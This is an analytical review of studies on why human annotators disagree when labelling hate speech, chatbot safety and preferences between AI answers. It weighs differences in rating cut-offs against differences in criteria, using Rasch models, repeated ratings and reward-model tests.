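Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in judgments about AI, including the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers used software to look for pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and found seven. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other.

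| Pair with the same request | Average harm ratings | Share of people whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs of prompts, 70.8% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people whose ratings differed widely had no settled view of the request and formed a judgment from the wording in front of them.

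This conclusion depends on the prompts being equivalent, which is doubtful for two of the pairs. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output. People rated the first almost 15 points higher on average, which suggests they saw a difference in meaning. One of the app prompts says the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat a statement of safe intentions in another pair as a reason for a lower harm rating. The Goldman Sachs prompts are a better match, but nearly everyone found them harmless, so there was little to disagree about.

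Mistakes are easier to recognize in the four pairs where one prompt was meant to be worse. In 7.9% of 392 cases, people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of criteria that would justify these ratings, though Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the person may have mixed up the ends of the scale.

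In PRISM, their other dataset, some annotators rated the same exchange more than once. One rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers examined only the 44 repeats where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these cases do not show how often people contradict themselves. Among similar exchanges in general, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs according to the paper's main text, but 55% according to an appendix.

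Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme with how much they varied among random sets of prompts. A difference in cut-offs could produce the same result. For example, a strict annotator might rate every prompt about weapons 90 and every other prompt 0, while a lenient one gives 90 only to the worst prompts about weapons. Only the lenient annotator's ratings for weapons vary, so that annotator is inconsistent by this measure, even if both would repeat every rating exactly.

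A developer who removed the "inconsistent" annotators might therefore get a stricter panel rather than a more reliable one. In the researchers' simulations, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

### Separating change from lasting differences

Asking people the same questions twice shows how much disagreement to expect even among people who judge alike. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same AI answer after three days in 68% of 75 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, people would repeat their choices at this rate if they picked their usual favorite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with exactly the same preferences would then also disagree in 32% of comparisons.

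Older research on categories allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Verheyen and colleagues cite a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which 17% of answers went against the majority and people changed 12% of their answers after a month. Two random participants must have disagreed on between 17% and 28% of the questions. The figure is 17% if all the minority answers were on questions that divided people evenly, and 28% if every question had the same share of minority answers (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). If everyone had judged alike, two people would still have disagreed on about 12% of the questions, as often as one person changed their own answers. Inconsistency within each person could therefore account for between two fifths and seven tenths of the apparent disagreement between people.

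In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each rated 60 images again after five months. The correlation was 0.788 between a person's first and second ratings and 0.673 between different people's ratings. Two people with identical views could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.79, because neither is fully consistent. Dividing 0.673 by 0.788 gives 0.85, a rough estimate of how similar the annotators' underlying judgments were.

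In other tasks, most of the disagreement seems to be between people. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, their second rating was always within one point of their first, though two random ratings would be that close about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.373 for overall similarity.

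The timing of the repeats matters too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people to choose between kidney patients in five sessions, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. People are unlikely to change their values within a session, so if someone answers a repeated choice differently in the same session, the difference is probably due to chance. If their answers differ more between sessions than within them, their judgment has probably changed.

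Few researchers who collect labels for language processing check whether annotators agree with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive, only 56 of which reported asking the same annotators again. One person interviewed for the paper said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Repeated questions alone cannot distinguish a lasting difference in cut-offs from a lasting difference in criteria. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent. But a crossing that recurs in the same direction when the questions are repeated is much better evidence of different criteria than one that appears in a single set of labels. In the earlier example of two annotators with the same scale and cut-off, chance made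 them cross on answers 2 and 3 about 11% of the time. If they judged both answers again without remembering their first labels, they would cross in the same direction both times in only about 0.6% of cases.

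## Labels for hateful and harmful text

Annotators should be most likely to share a scale when they label harm. Nearly everyone would rate a call for genocide as more harmful than an insult, and an insult as more harmful than a remark about the weather, so the items have a rough order before anyone labels them. To answer a yes/no question, each annotator has to choose a cut-off somewhere along that order, and to answer a question with five graded answers, they have to choose four. Differences in cut-offs should therefore be easier to see in labels of harm than in pairwise comparisons, which don't require a cut-off.

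### Ten questions and one scale

The shared-scale approach to hate speech comes largely from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) objected to the usual practice of asking only whether a comment is hate speech. They compared this to a weather forecast that can only call the day hot or cold. They wanted a continuous score that runs from supportive comments to calls for genocide.

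*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 American annotators. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment they rated. Nine covered its sentiment, whether it was respectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanizing, whether it attacked or defended a group, whether it called the group inferior or superior, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The tenth asked directly whether it was hate speech.

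Each annotator saw only 26 comments, so someone who rated few of them as hateful might have had a high cut-off or might have received mild comments. To separate these possibilities, the researchers took six of each annotator's comments from a small reference set, in which each comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. They gave each of the other comments to about four people, with enough overlap that shared comments linked every pair of annotators, directly or through other annotators.

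Their statistical model extends the Rasch model to graded answers and several questions. It predicts how likely an annotator is to choose answer *k* instead of the next milder answer, *k* − 1:

log [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>*k*</sub>

Here θ is how hateful the comment is and δ is how hateful a comment must be before people tend to say yes to the question. The estimates of δ ran from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. The term τ<sub>*k*</sub> allows some steps between answers to be harder to take than others. The annotator's own term, α, is in effect the height of their cut-off. Kennedy and colleagues call it severity, which is confusing because an annotator with high severity needs more convincing that a comment is hateful and so gives *milder* ratings.

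Suppose Ana has a severity of −1 and Ben a severity of 1, and both read a comment with a score of 1.51 that calls its targets "human cockroaches". If the questions allowed only yes or no, Ana would say yes to the question about dehumanization (δ = 0.61) with probability 0.87 and Ben with probability 0.48. For the question about violence (δ = 2.22), the probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.15. Ben is less likely than Ana to say yes to either question, but both are more likely to say yes to the one about dehumanization.

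Kennedy and colleagues expect raters who differ greatly in severity to rate the same comment differently, and ask only that each rater be consistent, so they don't treat low agreement as a sign of bad labels. Sachdeva and colleagues report that agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions. Alpha rose for every question whose answers they merged into fewer options, so some of the disagreement was about degree, such as whether to "agree" or "strongly agree" that a comment is insulting.

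The differences in severity also seem to be real. The model's reliability in telling annotators' severities apart was 0.94, where 1 would mean no estimation error. That figure is probably too high, because someone who dislikes a comment may rate it high on all ten questions, so the ten ratings are not fully independent. Each annotator also did the whole task in one sitting (median 49 minutes), so the figure doesn't measure whether a person's severity stays the same from week to week.

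The model assumes a single scale. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that the Rasch approach requires researchers to obtain data that fit the model instead of choosing a model to fit the data. Kennedy and colleagues found the fit of each question acceptable, but they checked it after removing many annotators. They excluded people whose ratings were much more erratic or much more uniform than the model predicted, and people who rarely reported that a comment was about any group. These two rules removed 24% of annotators, and further checks, such as those on location and speed, brought the total to 31.6%.

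Much of this filtering was sensible. Annotators could skip most of the remaining questions by saying that a comment was not about any group, and some reported a group in only one of their 26 comments. But a model with one scale would also classify annotators as erratic if they carefully applied different criteria. If someone saw little harm in crude insults and a great deal in polite claims that a group is inferior, the model could treat those ratings only as noise. A good fit among the remaining annotators is therefore weak evidence that annotators in general share a scale.

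### When a comment targets the annotator's own group

The model gives each annotator one severity for all comments. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset to test whether an annotator's severity depends on whom a comment targets. They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then compared the two severities for each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds.

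For the median Black annotator, severity was 0.35 lower for comments about Black people, which multiplied the odds of a more hateful rating by 1.42. For the median white annotator, the difference was close to zero and in the other direction, multiplying the odds by 0.97. In a second analysis covering eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all gave significantly more hateful ratings to comments about their own group, while Latinx annotators, who were also numerous, did not.

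Politics and gender mattered as well as race. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to rate comments about Black people as hateful, relative to comments about white people, and women were more inclined to do so than men. Income and education made no significant difference. Individuals within each group also varied widely. For most of them, the researchers could not show a lean either way, which is unsurprising because the annotators in this comparison had rated only about six relevant comments each.

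The effect also depends on the question. Black annotators saw more disrespect, insult and humiliation than white annotators did in a comment abusing a Black person, but both groups gave it similar ratings for violence. Women saw more insult than men did in a comment belittling female comedians, but both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A developer who had collected only the yes/no hate speech label for the second comment would have missed the difference in how insulting women and men found it.

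These results are a problem for the shifted-boundary account. Suppose two comments have the same average rating for hatefulness, but one insults Ana's group and the other insults Ben's. If each has a lower cut-off for insults to their own group, Ana may flag only the first and Ben only the second. Fixed cut-offs on a single scale cannot produce this kind of crossing except by chance.

Lowering Ana's cut-off by 0.35 for one comment has exactly the same effect on her labels as moving that comment 0.35 higher on her scale. No set of ratings can therefore show whether Ana and Ben share a scale but shift their cut-offs, or place the comments differently. If cut-offs can move freely from comment to comment, a shared scale can fit any labels, and the account no longer predicts anything.

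With a small correction, the single scale could still fit these labels. An annotator could have one cut-off for comments about their own group and another for everything else, while the order of comments *within* each set stays the same for everyone. Researchers could test this. The average effect is also modest, since a shift of 0.35 is about a sixth of the standard deviation of scores in the dataset (about 2.06). If comments about Black people and comments about white people had the same normal distribution of scores, the median Black annotator and the median white annotator would disagree on the order of only about 5% of pairs containing one comment about each group.

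Knowledge could explain part of the effect, because people may recognize slurs against their own group more easily. The survey reduced this problem by underlining known slurs and showing a note about the group each might refer to, but it could not do the same for allusions or stereotypes. If knowledge is the cause, better notes might bring the ratings closer together.

### Two groups of annotators in an Italian study

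A more direct test is to use a statistical model that estimates how many scales the annotators need. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues did this in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026), using Italian comments about immigration posted on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between 2014 and 2024. They chose 3,000 comments from almost 40,000 that contained relevant keywords, taking equal numbers from six combinations of sentiment and offensiveness. Ten paid annotators with minimal training each labeled all 3,000 comments as racist or not racist.

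All the annotators agreed on 29% of the comments, calling 23.8% not racist and 5.2% racist. One annotator called 379 comments racist and another called 1,575 racist. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which by the usual standards is too low for reliable labels.

The model has a scale for each group and a cut-off for each person, like the mixture model that sorted students by their ideas of sport. It sorted the annotators into two groups, of six and four. The published estimates can be used to calculate the point at which each annotator would say "racist" half the time. In the table, 0 is the average comment and 1 is one standard deviation more racist than average, as the annotator's group sees it.

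| Group | Annotators | Cut-offs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −0.05, 0.02, 0.13, 0.63, 0.70, 1.38 |
| Second | 4 | −0.08, 0.02, 0.95, 1.10 |

Both groups include people who flag about half of all comments and people who flag far fewer, so the model has not just separated annotators with low cut-offs from those with high ones. Within each group, the shifted-boundary account describes the annotators fairly well.

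The two groups' scales have a correlation of 0.60, while the lowest correlation for the student groups was 0.73. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two groups would put about 30% of pairs of comments in opposite orders. Comments that both groups considered racist tended to contain offensive language and stereotypes, and comments that neither group considered racist read like news reports. Comments the groups disagreed on contained more political terms and expressed opinions about events.

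The two groups' criteria are unclear. Political terms were common both in the comments that only the first group found racist and in those that only the second did, so the vocabulary is not enough to tell what either group objected to. One group might care more about hostile generalizations and the other about particular policies, but annotators were not asked for their reasons.

The evidence for two scales is also incomplete. Cucco and colleagues' model, which allows the scales to be correlated, predicted the labels much better than a version in which they had to be uncorrelated, so the groups have a good deal in common. But they report no comparison with a model that has one scale and ten cut-offs, which is the comparison that matters here. Their method could have put everyone in one group, so finding two is some evidence for a real division, but it does not show how much worse a single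 scale would have done.

The model also assigns each annotator to exactly one group, so, like the earlier mixture model, it could make a gradual range of opinion look like two distinct groups. The sample is very small, with ten annotators and only four in one of the groups. Cucco and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar social backgrounds. A more varied panel might disagree more, though even these annotators disagreed a lot.

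### The safety of chatbot conversations

A chatbot's answer can be unsafe for reasons other than hate speech. In the DICES safety labels, a "yes" to any of 16 questions counted as "unsafe", so one annotator might object to a medical claim and another to a stereotype, and both judgments would get the same overall label. Annotators who agree on that label may therefore have applied different criteria.

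Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations that 104 annotators rated, and compared the experts' labels with the majority vote. The two differed on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on only 4%. A difference in cut-offs would produce this pattern, with the experts flagging nearly everything the majority flagged and many other conversations too.

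Two other explanations are possible. First, a majority vote hides minority judgments, so a conversation that 45% of annotators called unsafe counts as safe. Individual annotators may therefore have been closer to the experts than the vote suggests. Second, the experts wrote the guidelines for this kind of work, and they may have looked for everything the other annotators looked for plus policy breaches that a layperson would not notice. They would then flag more conversations than the majority and rarely miss one that the majority flagged, so the two sets of labels would nest even though the criteria were different.

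Aroyo and colleagues compared how often demographic groups of annotators gave each label and how well the members of each group agreed with one another. Neither comparison can show whether the groups differ in how readily they call something unsafe or in which things they find unsafe. Two groups may both call a third of conversations unsafe but choose different ones, and two groups with equal internal agreement may agree on different things.

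*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question directly, using AI-generated images and online comments rather than conversations. In the image dataset, annotators of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated harm from 0 to 4, and trained experts labeled the same images safe or unsafe. For each group, the researchers took the images given each score and calculated the share that the experts had labeled unsafe. If the group orders harm as the experts do, this share should rise with the score.

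Suppose the shares for one group are 10%, 25%, 45%, 70% and 90%. Its order matches the experts' across the scale. If another group's shares are 10%, 45%, 40%, 45% and 90%, it agrees with the experts about the extremes, but a 3 from this group is no more likely than a 1 to mean that the experts saw a violation. The Latinx and East Asian groups came closer to this second pattern than the other groups did. They separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as everyone else, but their finer distinctions matched the experts' less well. This fits a version of the color analogy in which people agree about clear cases and differ about those in between, except that here they differ in how they order the in-between cases as well as in where they put the cut-off.

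When Mishra and colleagues compared ratings with the combined judgment of all the other annotators instead of the experts' labels, Black annotators' ratings matched least well, in both fine and broad distinctions. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless ratings should have matched the experts' labels badly too, and Black annotators had not stood out in that comparison. Black annotators seem to have ordered the images differently from the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may have covered harms to marginalized groups that the crowd tended to overlook.

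In the second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, groups differed both in their cut-offs for toxicity and in how they ordered the comments. Earlier work had found that religious annotators gave higher toxicity ratings, which is a difference in cut-offs. Mishra and colleagues add that the ratings of people who considered religion important also matched the crowd's ordering less closely. They point out that a model with a single scale would treat such differences in order as error.

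However, their measure does not completely separate order from cut-offs. A group gets the highest possible score only if it rates all its safe items in the lower half of the scale and all its unsafe items in the upper half. A group that agreed with everyone about the order but rarely used the top ratings could therefore score lower. For this reason, the comparison of Black annotators with two different references is more convincing than a low score against one.

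More recent work on AI answers shows more about how common disagreement is than about its form. *BeaverTails* is a public dataset of answers with safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two language models labeling it disagree on 10% to 20% of samples, and predicts that people would disagree more. These percentages fit either account. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on the safety of AI in mental health, attributes disagreement among experts to their different frameworks and norms, which would make it a difference in criteria.

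### How much cut-offs can explain

The Italian study gives a rough upper limit on how much disagreement different cut-offs on one scale can explain. Of 3,000 comments, one annotator called 379 racist and another 1,575. If the second had flagged every comment the first did, they would still have disagreed on 1,196 comments, or 40%. Any further disagreement would require comments that the first annotator flagged and the second did not, which different cut-offs alone can't produce.

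The same subtraction works for every pair of annotators. The published estimates imply how often each of the ten said "racist", and the difference between two annotators' rates is the minimum disagreement between them. Averaged over all 45 pairs, this minimum is about 18% of comments. With labels in these proportions, an alpha of 0.389 means that pairs disagreed on about 28% of comments, so cut-offs could explain up to about two thirds of the disagreement. In DICES, the experts and the majority disagreed on 34% of conversations, and the experts' flagging rate was 26 percentage points higher, so cut-offs could explain about three quarters of the disagreement.

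The true shares are probably lower, because this calculation attributes the whole difference in flagging rates to cut-offs. Some of that difference can come from what annotators count as racist. One who counts both slurs and hostile political remarks will flag more comments than one who counts only slurs. The method works best when annotators say yes at very different rates. If two people each flag half the comments, the minimum is zero and all their disagreement consists of crossings.

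Differences in criteria don't explain all of the remainder, either. In the Italian study, the remainder is about 10% of comments, and nobody labeled the comments twice. If judgments of racism are as unstable as answers about everyday categories, 12% of which changed after a month, chance could produce a large part of the crossings. But chance would not make the same six people tend to side with one another against the same four. If the two groups are real, some of the remainder must be lasting. Measuring how much would require a comparison with a one-scale model, on labels that were not used to fit either model.

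## Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

An annotator who only chooses the better of two answers doesn't need a cut-off. If everyone shares one scale of quality, people who label the same answers very differently should still choose the same answer from each pair. Comparisons distinguish the two accounts better than labels of harm do, because either a low cut-off or a broad idea of racism can produce a high rate of flagged comments.

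### Why cut-offs cancel

Suppose answer *x* has position *b*(*x*) on a shared scale, and an annotator's rating is that position minus the annotator's strictness, *t*. The difference between the annotator's ratings of *x* and *y* is

(*b*(*x*) − *t*) − (*b*(*y*) − *t*) = *b*(*x*) − *b*(*y*)

An annotator's strictness does not affect which of two answers they prefer. Suppose the answers have quality 7 and 5, and each annotator subtracts their strictness from an answer's quality to get its rating. Ana, with a strictness of 1, rates the answers 6 and 4, while Ben, with a strictness of 3, rates them 4 and 2. Ben gives the better answer the same rating that Ana gives the worse one, but both prefer the same answer. They would still agree if Ben squeezed all his ratings into a narrow range, as long as he never gave a lower rating to a better answer.

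That leaves chance. On a shared scale, the Bradley–Terry model gives everyone the same probability *p* of choosing the better answer, so two annotators choose different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

| Difference between the answers | Chance of choosing the better one | Chance that two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

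If annotators judge answers on a shared scale and differ only by chance, they should disagree often when two answers are close on that scale and rarely otherwise, and who ends up in the minority should be random. If Dev keeps choosing warm answers over informative ones while Ana keeps doing the opposite, they are probably using different criteria.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs in which one answer was rated "much better", because people often failed to repeat their choice when they had called an answer only slightly better. A filter like this removes many disagreements due to chance, but it keeps the pairs on which Ana and Dev have strong, opposite preferences.

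### Opposite choices on shared scales

Differences in annotators' cut-offs don't affect comparisons only if the choice depends on a single scale. Suppose everyone agrees that answer H scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, while answer L scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harm. Each annotator picks the most helpful answer whose harm is below a personal limit. Ana's limit is 3, which rules out H, so she chooses L. Ben's limit is 5, which allows both answers, so he chooses H.

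Ana and Ben prefer different answers even though they see the same qualities in the same amounts and differ only in their cut-off for an acceptable answer. This difference in strictness doesn't cancel out when they compare answers, because each of them first rules out the unacceptable answers and then chooses the most helpful of the rest. No single score for overall quality can represent both choices. If two people consistently prefer opposite answers, that is therefore good evidence against a single scale of overall quality, but it doesn't prove that they disagree about how helpful or harmful the answers are.

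If Ana and Ben differ only in their limits, Ana may choose the safer answer where Ben chooses the more harmful one, but never the reverse. If the reverse happened, different limits could not fully explain their disagreement. They should also agree whenever both answers are below both limits.

Different weights can produce the same split. Suppose annotators score an answer by multiplying its harm by a weight and subtracting the result from its helpfulness. An annotator with a weight of 0.5 gives H a 6 and L a 4.5, while one with a weight of 2 gives H a 0 and L a 3. To find out whether someone who chose L has a limit or a high weight, a researcher could replace L with an answer that has the same harm but a helpfulness of only 1. Ana's limit still rules out H, so she would choose the new answer. The annotator with a weight of 2 would switch to H, which scores 0 while the new answer scores −1.

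Psychologists commonly describe judgments as weighted sums like these. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews research in which people differed substantially in their weights, even when they were experienced at the task. In this research, people also became less consistent as they had more things to weigh. An overall preference between two long answers involves many qualities, so it may vary by chance more than a judgment about a single quality.

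#### Ties and ideal amounts

A tie option reintroduces cut-offs, because each annotator has to decide how large a difference to report. If one answer is 1 point better, Ana, who ignores differences below 0.5, names a winner, while Ben, who ignores differences below 1.5, calls it a tie. An agreement coefficient counts this as a disagreement, although neither of them prefers the worse answer. Opposite winners are much more informative than a winner and a tie for testing whether people share a scale.

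When a quality has an ideal amount, such as length or formality, people with different ideals can choose opposite winners, as with the necklace answers. But they will still agree about many pairs. An annotator who wants 100 words and one who wants 300 would both choose a 400-word answer over a 500-word one, because it is closer to both ideals. If nearly all the answers in a dataset are longer than either annotator wants, the two could therefore appear to share a preference for brevity.

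### The same experts in two formats

To measure how much the format matters, researchers need the same people to both rate and compare the same items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three types of painting. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities, choosing a winner or a tie.

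The specialists used the rating scale differently from one another. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation could come from the paintings, since the three groups judged different ones.

Zhao and colleagues then converted each specialist's ratings into comparisons. The painting with the higher rating won, and equal ratings made a tie. The specialists agreed more in the direct comparisons (Fleiss' kappa of 0.373) than in the converted ones (0.306). All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs in the direct comparisons and 28.7% in the converted ones.

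Strictness does not readily explain this difference, because the conversion had already removed most of its effect by comparing each specialist's ratings only with that person's other ratings. The effects of rounding remained. Suppose two paintings are at 3.2 and 3.8 on a shared scale. A specialist who starts giving 4s at 3.5 rates them 3 and 4, so the second painting wins, while one who starts at 3.9 gives both a 3, which becomes a tie. Different cut-offs can therefore turn wins into ties after the conversion, but they cannot reverse which painting wins.

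The order of the tasks may also have helped, because the specialists already knew the paintings when they began comparing them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

Even in direct comparisons, two specialists gave the same answer only about 63% to 70% of the time, as calculated from the published shares of unanimous and near-unanimous pairs. When individual specialists saw 30 of the pairs again, they matched their own earlier answers 78% to 93% of the time.

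Some of the disagreement therefore probably lasts. However, the specialists saw the repeated pairs during the same phase of the study, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they were. Some of the lasting disagreement is about when to call a tie, since one specialist never called one and another called ties for 25.7% of pairs.

Comparing answers may also change what people pay attention to. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) examined people's explanations of their ratings and rankings of AI answers. In one case where the ratings and the ranking conflicted, the explanations of the ratings mainly described what was good about each answer. The explanations of the ranking described differences between the answers, such as the losing one being "a bit unnatural". Comparing the answers seems to have made naturalness matter more.

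One person's ratings and rankings can conflict even within a few minutes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots side by side, then rated each conversation and ranked the chatbots. The chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% for random choices. Differences in strictness between people cannot explain the mismatches, because both judgments came from the same person. If people agree with themselves only this often, some of the disagreement between people must also come from inconsistency.

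### Three raters and eight systems

Researchers can also use ratings to test for a shared scale without asking anyone to compare answers. If Ben is simply one point stricter than Ana, his average rating of each AI system should be one point lower than hers. Statisticians call a departure from this pattern an interaction between raters and systems.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured this interaction in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models summarized the emotion in each of 290 Bangla sentences with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated every summary from 1 to 5. Their averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so they differed greatly in strictness.

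The three raters differed in more than strictness, because strictness alone would have left their rankings of the eight systems about the same. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 for the three pairs of raters. All three agreed on which system was better for only five of the 28 pairs of systems, while three people ranking at random would agree on about seven. Claude-3-Haiku came third when the researchers included all three raters, first when they left out one, and last when they left out another.

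Each rater gave each system 290 ratings, so isolated slips cannot explain these rankings. The mean square for the interaction between rater and system was about 32 times that for the leftover variation. Calculations from the published analysis nevertheless put the interaction at only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 22% for differences in strictness and 0.7% for average differences between systems. The disagreement visible in the raw ratings is therefore mainly about cut-offs, but the raters also disagreed about the order of the systems, which matters to anyone trying to find the best one.

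Length seems to be one reason the raters disagree. Each additional emoji in a summary raised one person's ratings by 0.329 points and another's by 0.085, and had no clear effect on the third person's. The upper limit of the scale may have reduced some of these effects, since a rater who gives mostly 4s and 5s has little room to reward a longer summary. But the limit wouldn't make one rater prefer a system that another ranks near the bottom.

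Three people's emoji ratings can't show how common such differences are among annotators of ordinary chatbot answers, but they do show how easily an average can mislead. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking these systems reliably would require 27 annotators for the same 290 sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three annotators. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly concludes that when agreement about creative writing is near chance, a majority vote depends on which annotators happened to take part.

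### Why annotators disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose work includes the necklace question, provide the most detailed evidence on ordinary chatbot answers. They used about 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. Annotators for HelpSteer2 rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and converting these ratings into preferences removes most of the effect of some annotators being stricter than others.

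To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. They often found several causes for one disagreement, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column of the table applies the distinctions between limits, ideal amounts and criteria to their list.

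| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Different readings of the request |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | Different ideal amounts |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | Different criteria |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Different criteria |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Different ideal amounts |
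| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Different harm limits or weights |
| Refusals | What the AI can do | 4% | 4% | Different criteria |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Different harm limits or weights |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Different criteria |
| Errors | False or defective content | 14% | 24% | Missed errors or different weights |

None of the ten causes is a simple difference in strictness, which is expected when people compare answers. Most fit the different-category account, but for different reasons. Two people who disagree about complexity may both want an explanation at their own level, but one may know more physics. When a request is unclear, they may value the same things but interpret the request differently. For example, one HelpSteer2 user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the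 first person, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. A clearer request might have prevented that disagreement without changing anyone's criteria.

Harm limits matter mainly in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. In one example, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. An annotator with a low limit might reject the list however useful it seems, as Ana rejects H. Another might read it as advice about harmless methods, so even here the annotators may disagree about whether the list is harmful.

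#### How much could be chance?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and are not simple noise, but the amount of disagreement is not enough to show this. If all annotators shared the same favorite in every pair and each picked it 88% of the time, four annotators would still be divided on about 40% of pairs, close to the 39% found in MultiPref. This calculation ignores ties and degrees of preference. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were consistent less than 88% of the time.

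The list of causes is better evidence, but it also has limits. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and looked for them only in disputed pairs. Many pairs of answers differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so the share they attributed to length doesn't show how much more common such differences are in disputed pairs. The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6.

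The most convincing cases of real disagreement are pairs where at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Chance is hard to rule out even for these pairs, since people sometimes don't repeat a strong preference when asked again. But a close call should usually produce weak preferences.

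#### A test with reward models

If annotators disagree mainly on close calls, a reward model should usually give two disputed answers similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One of them predicted HelpSteer2 ratings from each pair's combined label. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the result for agreement than for ties.

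The researchers also tried to detect strongly disputed pairs by looking for small differences between the two answers' scores. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a disputed pair has a smaller difference than an undisputed one. The models that gave each answer a single score reached between 0.400 and 0.494, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of a combined label did not help.

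This counts against the idea that most strong disagreements are close calls on a shared scale, but the test is imperfect. The models picked the answer an annotator preferred only 64% to 68% of the time, so a small difference in their scores is a rough guide to a close call. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also did not count a pair as disputed if nobody had more than a slight preference, and those pairs would best fit the shared-scale explanation.

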